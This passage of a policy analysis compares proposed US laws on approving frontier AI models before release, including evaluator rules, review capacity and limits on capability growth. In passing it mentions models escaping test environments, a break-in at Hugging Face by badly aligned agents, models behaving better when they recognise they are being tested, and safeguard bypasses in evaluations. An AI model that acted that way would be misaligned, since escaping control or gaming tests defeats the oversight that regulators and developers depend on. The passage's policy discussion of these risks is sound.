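During those 18 months, the government could halt a model without having a standard to judge it by. Lutnick was in that position in June 2026, though export law gave him a much weaker legal basis for a halt than the new Act would. Congress could partly address this by writing a few interim rules into the statute. For example, it could bar the release of any model with a known universal jailbreak for cyberattacks until the developer had fixed it and a tester had confirmed the fix.

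Eighteen months may also be optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled which incidents operators must report.

The June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, called the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many state laws. LawAI, a legal research group, argued that Congress should not pass it as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. A supporter of the July version, quoted by Capitol Releases, still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, California's requirements could lapse months before any federal ones began. The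 three bills now before Congress avoid this problem because none overrides stronger state laws.

### One model under two of the proposals

Suppose a company plans to release a hosted model on 1 April 2029. On 1 March, an outside evaluator gets past the model's safeguards and finds that it takes control of a simulated water-treatment plant in three of ten attempts. The evaluator can't say whether the model would also succeed against a real plant defended by staff.

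Under the MONITOR Act, the company would bear the consequences of that uncertainty. The regulator would have good reason to withhold approval until the company had strengthened its safeguards and the evaluator had tested them again. If the new safeguards held and the regulator approved the model on 10 April, the company would launch nine days late. If the regulator had a backlog, the company might wait until June for approval of safeguards it had finished in March.

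Under Anthropic's draft, the same uncertainty would be the government's problem. An evaluator who believed the risk was imminent would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, so until 4 March. Commerce would then have 28 days to get a court order before the launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out what it would have to show:

- The danger comes from a cyberattack, a bioweapon or a model escaping its developer's control.
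- More than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, or the damage could exceed $1 billion.
- The risk is both foreseeable and imminent.

Commerce could easily prove the first point here, and the second is plausible if the plant serves a large city. It could lose the case on the third, because nobody has threatened a water plant and the company's lawyers would say that three successes against an undefended simulation do not make an attack imminent. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode notes that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. If Commerce had not won by 1 April, the company could launch.

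A sensible official might reach the same view of the same evidence under either law. The outcome differs because one law makes the company wait while people are unsure and the other lets it sell the model. Either law would allow an appeal. Under ordinary administrative law, a company can usually ask a court to review an agency's refusal, but its model would stay off the market during the case. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to rule before the model could be blocked.

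An evaluator might also think the danger was serious but a year away. The 72-hour duty would then not apply, and Commerce might hear nothing before the launch.

### Amodei's blocking power and Anthropic's draft

In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that the government be able to block a model based on outside assessors' findings. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describes the leaked draft as the company's published policy ideas translated into legislative language.

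The draft gives the assessors much less weight than Amodei's proposal implied. They would report to Commerce, but Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, and the judge could disagree with both. Cimino concedes that the standard for halting a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. In comments reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino defends the court's role because the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused. He adds that the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds came directly from California law, and that it is probably time to reconsider them.

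Cimino compares the procedure with the way courts handle urgent dangers at work. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Secretary can ask a federal judge to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue a temporary order, lasting at most five days, without first hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz replies that ordinary workplace dangers are a poor comparison for irreversible harms, and that government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

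He has the better argument about speed, and Cimino has the better one about abuse. Congress could satisfy both by letting Commerce halt a release on its own authority for, say, five days. After that, the model could launch unless a judge extended the halt. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days without a judge ruling on whether it should be. Under a five-day limit, the department would have had to produce its evidence in the first week.

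It is also unclear how well the draft would protect Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino says it does not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the Commerce Department could send another letter like Lutnick's without going to the court, because the safeguard would not apply to the power the government actually used. If Stanciuc is right, Congress would be replacing a power that works within hours with one that might take weeks.

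Cimino said that Anthropic would revise its wording on state laws and was open to discussing the rest further. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical of the draft, thinks it improved on the July FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. The draft left out Amodei's more recent proposals for pacing AI development because Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy language. Six weeks later, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors had put their own version of the idea into a bill.

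### Deadlines and provisional approval

Government testers can be slow, so some proposals give them a deadline. Under OpenAI's proposed federal rules, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI did not finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that such a rule would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's staffing allows. For example, if CAISI could finish two evaluations a month and developers submitted four models, half the models would be released without a completed evaluation.

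A law can also treat an application as refused if the agency misses its deadline. This protects the public when the agency is understaffed, but developers can then be refused only because the agency lacked the staff to respond. The better default depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

US drug law requires explicit approval to sell a new drug, but not to begin testing it on people. A company that wants to start testing sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days if the agency does not object. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application to sell a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review, or six months for a priority application, but the company cannot start selling just because the agency is late. The company can therefore proceed without a decision while the drug reaches a few hundred closely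 watched patients, but needs approval before it could reach millions.

The law could allow a limited preview of a hosted model for 20 vetted companies if officials do not respond within 30 days, but require a decision from them before general release.

The FDA can also approve drugs provisionally. For some serious diseases, it accepts an early sign that a drug works, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company keeps studying whether patients live longer or feel better. If the later trials fail, the agency can withdraw the drug. An AI regulator could similarly approve a hosted model for six months, require the developer to log attempted attacks and report jailbreaks, and state in advance which findings would end the approval. This works only while the developer can still switch the model off, but it would let the developer bring its product to market and let the regulator learn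 from real use, which tests imitate poorly.

A drug company and the FDA usually agree before the final trials which result will count as success, so the company cannot choose a more favorable measure afterwards. None of the AI cases so far has had such an agreement between a developer and a government.

But the comparison with drug approval fails in several ways. A drug has a stated use, and the approved molecule stays the same, whereas people use one model for thousands of purposes and the developer may change it every few weeks. A trial with several thousand patients can detect a side effect that harms one in a hundred, but no trial is large enough to measure the chance of a single catastrophe that might never happen. Victims of a cyberattack, unlike patients in a trial, have not agreed to take part. Some models also seem to recognise when they are being tested and behave better, which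 drugs can't do. A ten-month review would be far too slow for AI companies, and copying the FDA's evidence standard would not necessarily make the findings reliable.

### Private evaluators or government staff

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors prefer licensed private evaluators because they expect these evaluators to keep up with the technology. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) argues that private organisations are inherently more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same tools as the frontier companies. Private evaluators could presumably also pay enough to attract engineers from those companies, which CAISI would struggle to do on $10 million a year.

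This design is weak because the developer chooses and pays its own evaluators. Anthropic's draft permits such payments as long as they do not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that without licensing, evaluators will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". If evaluators needed a government licence, they could lose it for being too lenient. The regulator could address the conflict of interest more directly by assigning evaluators at random or paying them from a common fund.

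Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Developers may therefore have to hire auditors before Congress decides who is qualified. If they all meet the deadline, the first audits will probably begin while the three bills' licensing rules and government standards are still proposals.

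The SAFE AI Act would put government staff inside the companies instead. They could watch a model during development and raise a problem months before launch, when it is cheaper to fix. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that a similar idea, truly independent monitors within AI companies, was one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, though his own bill leaves the testing to private organisations.

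Aviation shows the risk of evaluators being too close to the companies they assess. The Federal Aviation Administration lets selected employees of Boeing and other manufacturers check designs on its behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest, and Congress tightened the agency's control over those employees in 2020. The government would pay evaluators under the SAFE AI Act, which removes the most obvious conflict. But they would still work alongside the people they assess every day and might hope to work for them later. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would a ban on moving straight to a company they had examined.

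### The case for binding rules and the objection of delay

Supporters of binding standards point to the failures of voluntary ones. When announcing the outline of the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs said that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" and hack other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Maloy, the draft's only Republican sponsor, said more mildly that developers should show they have done their homework before a system is widely used. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), signatories ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies ask for government-set standards and independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment.

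Delay is the most obvious drawback. A month's wait keeps a useful model from hospitals and programmers, and it keeps a better security tool from defenders while attackers may be using other tools. The length of the delay depends heavily on when testing starts. Evaluators who have followed a model through training might need only a few days with the final version, so the SAFE AI Act could delay launches less than a lighter law under which outsiders first see the finished product. Congress could also require a new review only when a model's capabilities rise significantly, and let developers release minor updates after giving notice.

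### Favouritism and large companies' advantage

An administration that can approve models can also delay models from a company it dislikes. Anthropic has good reason to worry about this, given its treatment in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the company is more afraid of having rules enforced against it than of a government that can't enforce rules against anyone. That may be unfair to Anthropic, but its draft does guard much more carefully against models being wrongly blocked than against models being wrongly released.

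An ordinary licensing system, with published criteria and appeals, would make favouritism harder to hide, but it would not eliminate it, since an official can always ask for one more test. However, Anthropic lost Fable 5 and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 without any licensing law, and Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalising what the administration already does. The realistic choice is therefore often between a written power and an unwritten one, and companies can at least challenge a written power by pointing to its terms.

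Rules can also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more customers. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit this by covering developers based on how much they invest in AI research and development. Scott Franklin, one of its original sponsors, says it targets only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Spending may be a better test than computing power now that developers train leading models with fewer operations, but it could miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply by adapting an open model.

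The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry critics still objected to the auditing and data-sharing rules in the June version. A newcomer close to the spending limit would have the most to fear, because it would face its first full review with little experience and less cash than its rivals. Free advice from the regulator before submission, like the advice the FDA gives drug companies, would help the newcomer more than an exemption from testing.

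### Open weights and foreign developers

Approval before release matters most for open-weight models, and it also burdens them most. If Commerce won its case four days after a company published a model's weights, the court order would protect almost nobody, and neither would an emergency halt or a kill switch.

Open-weight developers fear that an approval rule would amount to a ban, since they cannot stop users from removing a model's safeguards. A fair rule would approve any model that falls below the danger threshold with its safeguards removed. Most open models would probably pass such a test today. For those that failed, it seems reasonable to refuse approval for releasing the weights but allow a hosted version.

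Approval rules would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. Congress could bar an unapproved Chinese model from American app stores and cloud services, much as China requires foreign and domestic companies to get approval before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. But it could not stop someone in Texas from downloading the weights from a site abroad. If an American company had to wait for approval and a foreign rival published a similar model in the meantime, the delay would have given defenders some time and lost the American company some customers.

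This is a good reason to set the danger threshold high, so that American developers have to wait for approval only when a model is well ahead of what anyone can already download. It is a much weaker reason to require no approval at all, because even a few months' lead over foreign copies gives defenders time to fix flaws.

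## Why rules often follow release, and whether they should come first

The US government withdrew a frontier model, and China approved its first public chatbots, before either government had published a final standard for judging them. Some of this delay comes from how developers build models, and better drafting of the rules would not remove it. Some also comes from choices that companies and governments could make differently.

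### Abilities that appear only after training

A developer knows how much computing power a training run will use, but knows only roughly what the finished model will be able to do. One reason, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that training goals only partly match what developers want. A model may learn to predict the next word, while the developer wants a helpful and accurate product. Kaplan writes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but reinforcement learning then adds abilities. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits arrived about seven months ahead of the trend.

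This uncertainty makes it hard to write a rule that depends on predicting what next year's models will do. It is much less of a problem for a conditional rule, which applies only if a model reaches a specified capability. For example, OpenAI described a Critical cyberattack capability in April 2025, more than a year before it had a model that reached that level.

### Tests that models outgrow

A capability rule also needs a test that still separates dangerous models from harmless ones when the rule takes effect. An Anthropic essay reposted by 53AI describes a benchmark on which AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. The essay also quotes METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

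METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In METR's original results, the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, testers who make their hardest tasks eight times longer gain only a year (three doublings). Models do not yet help much with this work. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

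A law that names one benchmark will therefore probably outlast it. Legislators can avoid this by naming a body to choose the test, though that body then has to keep the test current.

### Slow laws and private information

Major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so lawmakers added one during the negotiations. That chapter became enforceable more than five years after the proposal.

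The gap may be widening. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of progress, driven by models that reason through a problem before answering. Governments can also move faster. The White House finished its review framework in 60 days, but consulted only a few companies on the draft and did not publish the result.

Even a fast legislature would lack much of the evidence it needs. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how the model did in internal tests, but they have legitimate reasons, such as security, to keep some of this private. Outsiders can't easily reproduce the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues report that these costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs would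 cost over $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

Companies also keep some of their best models in-house. Kaplan's December charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Anyone who wrote a standard that month from public test results would have based it on weaker models than Anthropic already had.

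Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how they divide their computing power. These figures would help legislators, but some questions remain open even to people with close access. METR saw much more evidence at Anthropic than it could publish, and reports that much of the withheld material had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

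### Competition and incidents

A company that spends another month on testing loses sales, while people outside the company would suffer most of the damage from a cyberattack that the tests might have prevented. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure. Governments are similarly tempted to put speed ahead of safety when they think a rival country will not slow down.

Anthropic's recent decisions show that commercial pressure is strong but does not decide everything. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The shortest wait Dario Amodei had recommended was 60 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the difference to pressure from investors. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026)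 reports that the company had raised $81 billion in a record share sale earlier that month. Yet Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Politicians often spend little time on a danger until something goes wrong. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. With AI, the warnings have so far been much milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting to slow down: the break-in at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, and AI's growing role in building its successors.

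Rules that follow an incident also tend to focus on that kind of incident. President Trump's order, which followed Mythos Preview, covered hacking but not biological weapons.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Later governments understood traffic and pollution much better, but by then people had built their towns around the car.

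Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to prefer options that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. Applied to AI, his advice favours a hosted model over open weights, and a limited preview over an immediate general release.

Frontier models fit the dilemma only partly. They do become harder to control after release. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a repair can disrupt many services at once. But developers replace their models every few months, whereas cars have been in use for more than a century. Regulators may learn from one model too late to control it but in time to control the next, if the next one is dangerous in similar ways.

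The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. California's disclosure law is meant to ease this problem. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies that become hard to change, but the evidence dilemma also includes the risk that a bad rule becomes hard to change.

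Disclosure and testing rules are a sensible first step under both dilemmas, because they impose a fairly small burden if the danger proves small, and officials will learn about it sooner if it proves large.

### How many reviews would run at once

Developers release models so often that even a short review could overload the reviewers. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis. At that rate, if each review took 30 days, an average of about 2.4 Google models would be under review at once (4 models ÷ 49 days × 30 days).

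The calculation assumes that Google keeps up this pace, that every model needs a full review, and that each review starts as soon as the model is ready. It also assumes there are enough testers to run the reviews at the same time. The table shows results for different review lengths and adds a case in which three developers release models as often as Google did.

| Length of review | Where the length comes from | Reviews under way, one developer | Reviews under way, three developers |
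|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's wait before a new model helps build others | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 30 days | Maximum government access under the June order | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 60 days | Shortest wait that Amodei recommended | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| 90 days | Maximum in the May draft of the order | 7.3 | 22.0 |

The figure for a 30-day review falls from 2.4 to 1.8 if the seven weeks ran from the first launch to the fourth, because that period contains only three gaps between launches.

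With enough testers, Google could still release four models every seven weeks, each 30 days later than otherwise. If the testers could review only one model at a time, the delay would keep growing, because they would finish fewer than two reviews every seven weeks while four more models arrived. After a year, more than 17 models would be waiting or under review.

Models also don't all need the same review. Suppose only one of the four is a significant advance and needs the full 30 days, while the other three need a three-day check. The average falls to 0.8, about the same as if every review took ten days. Deciding which models need a full review therefore matters as much as deciding how long it should take. The short check would have to catch a model that the developer had wrongly described as a minor update.

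### The case for waiting

Some harms become visible only when many people use a model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. In a medical study, models that did well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Matching that variety of users and questions in a pre-release test would be difficult.

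This is good evidence for waiting when a harm is frequent enough to count and small enough to remedy, but it is a poor guide to catastrophes, because a regulator who waits to observe one will act too late to prevent it.

Early standards can also be wrong. California's computing threshold, for example, missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. With another year of evidence, legislators might have chosen a different measure, but the law's first-year review of the definition limits the harm if the first definition is a poor one.

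Supporters of late rules can also point to liability. A court can judge whether a developer took reasonable care given what people knew at the time, so the standard becomes stricter as knowledge improves, and no legislature has to predict the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability claims. Both want to keep liability, but neither thinks it is enough alone.

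The threat of a lawsuit can be a weak deterrent. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and the developer, the maker of an app and the user may all share the blame. A company also can't pay more than it has, so the threat deters it much less once the likely damage exceeds everything it owns. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast. For comparison, Anthropic's record share sale raised $81 billion.

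### The case for setting rules first

The most serious reason to set rules early is that some harms are irreversible. Nobody can recall downloaded weights or bring back people killed in an attack. No frontier model is publicly known to have caused a mass-casualty disaster, so the evidence about such harms comes from tests of dangerous skills and from incidents that did little lasting damage.

Setting rules before release can be worthwhile even if a disaster is unlikely. Suppose delaying a model by a month would cost the public $1 billion in lost benefits, but would prevent a $300 billion disaster if one were going to happen. If the chance of disaster were 1 per cent, the delay would be worth $3 billion, more than it costs. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $30 million, far less than it costs. There is little evidence for either probability, so informed people can look at the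 same tests and disagree. The calculation supports early rules for a few extreme dangers, but not for every fault a model might have.

The evidence that recalls are disruptive is stronger. The Fable 5 recall cut off every customer at once. A check before launch would have delayed access to a new tool without interrupting work that depended on it.

R Street, a think tank that is generally suspicious of regulation, objected to the lack of published criteria and warned that any later administration could use the same power against a company it found inconvenient. This is an argument for written rules, but such rules restrain officials only if a court or legislature will enforce them. They can also be unfair from the start if the largest companies help write them and smaller ones cannot.

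Splitting the rule into parts resolves much of the disagreement. A legislature can settle the procedural questions that the Fable 5 recall left open, such as who may halt a release and on what evidence, without knowing what the next model can do. Test questions and safeguards for everyday errors depend much more on experience, so officials can reasonably revise them after release.

### Thresholds with automatic consequences

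An if-then commitment is one way to act before the evidence is complete. It sets a threshold and what happens when a model crosses it. Developers' safety frameworks already contain such commitments. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what a company must do at each threshold. Amodei wants legislation to go further and block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

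Suppose a law applied to any model that completes a particular simulated attack in at least 10 per cent of attempts. The developer could not make such a model generally available until an outside team had spent 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. Officials would not have to argue about the rule during launch week, and they could not waive it for a company they liked.

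The law would also have to specify the test conditions, including the number of attempts. A model exactly at the threshold has a 35 per cent chance of failing all of ten attempts (0.9^10), but only about a 4 per cent chance of failing all of 30. An outside body should run the test, because a developer facing an automatic delay would have a reason to stop testing after a few failures.

Automatic rules will sometimes delay a harmless model. A quick appeal would help, as long as the model stayed off the market until someone had decided the appeal. Otherwise developers would appeal every time, and the delay would no longer be automatic.

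### Review during training and duties on internal use

Reviewers can start before the model is finished, as the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would. Amodei's September essay compares them with the supervisors who work inside some banks. If evaluators did 23 days of a 30-day review during training, the developer would wait only a week after training ended.

This shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the workload. Each review would still take 30 days whenever it began, so an average of 2.4 would still be under way at any time. The evaluators would also have to repeat their most important tests on the final version.

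A duty on internal use takes effect even earlier. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary version, which Amodei defends as long enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The dates of the company's recent internal models suggest that with a 90-day wait, researchers would always have worked with a model at least one generation old. They could not have used the August model to build others until November, when a newer one was already available. A 14-day wait leaves them with the newest model most of the time.

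The longer wait would slow Anthropic's development of new models. METR found in November that AI help was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times. That finding is also a reason for the wait, because it suggests how soon the models could improve faster than people can check them. A legal duty would make rivals wait too, which would remove Anthropic's main commercial reason for choosing 14 days. Inspectors would need access to records of which models each research team had used, since outsiders can't see this kind of breach.

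### Rules that expire unless renewed

Legislators who fear entrenching a mistake can give a rule an end date. If the rule works badly, they can let it lapse without winning a vote to repeal it. They also have to review the evidence at a set time, even if no recent incident has drawn their attention.

A good rule can lapse too. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protected companies that shared information about attacks, expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress failed to extend it during a budget dispute. Congress revived it in November, after companies had gone six weeks without its protection. An AI developer that disliked an expiring rule might also wait for it to lapse, or lobby for a deadlock over its renewal.

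It would be safer to let the numerical thresholds in a law expire and keep the duties permanent. For example, a threshold could last one year, and an agency would have to replace it by then. If task lengths keep doubling every four months, models will handle tasks eight times as long by the end of that year, so a longer term seems unwise. If the agency missed its deadline, every new model from a large developer could require a full review until the agency set a new threshold. Companies and overworked reviewers would then want the agency to finish on time. Rules about appeals and evidence go out of date more slowly and could last for several years.

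### Limits on the pace of capability growth

Governments can also gain time to set rules by slowing the development of models. Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on pretraining loss and other measures. Kaplan explains that each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Safety work would therefore have to come before the next jump in capability.

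One advantage of pretraining loss for this purpose is that developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, and therefore well before release. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

But a limit on loss alone would sometimes stop the wrong model. The table gives figures from the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which summarises Kaplan's argument. A lower loss means the model predicts text better, and a higher index score means it is more capable overall.

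| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If OpenAI had promised not to go below a loss of 0.890, it could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

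Kaplan also warns that a company can change its figure by adjusting how it trains a model or formats the evaluation, and that a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. A common limit would need a shared sample of text that no company had used in training.

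Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These reflect the danger more directly, but they are harder to measure and available later. A company could use both approaches by treating a loss limit as the point at which it must stop and test, then using the other measures to decide whether to continue.

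*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how companies use their chips. In its example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66 per cent of its computing power for research into new capabilities, while one that is slowing down uses 20 per cent for that research and 51 per cent to serve customers. Companies would record each computing job and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that basic records would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. Auditors would also need an agreed definition of capabilities research, since the same experiment may make a model both safer and more useful.

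The companies are an awkward choice to set these limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could help them stay ahead, which is one reason competition law restricts such agreements. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Under the SAFE AI Act, a government body could set the limits, though companies would still supply most of the data.

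The value of any slowdown depends on how people use the time. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but he thinks today's models are far more informative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

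Anthropic reports that its recent delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests the time was useful, though it's unclear how many of those issues staff would have found anyway. The company plans to begin pre-training in January 2027, or later if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it publishes beforehand what would count as enough progress, outsiders can check whether it followed its own rule.
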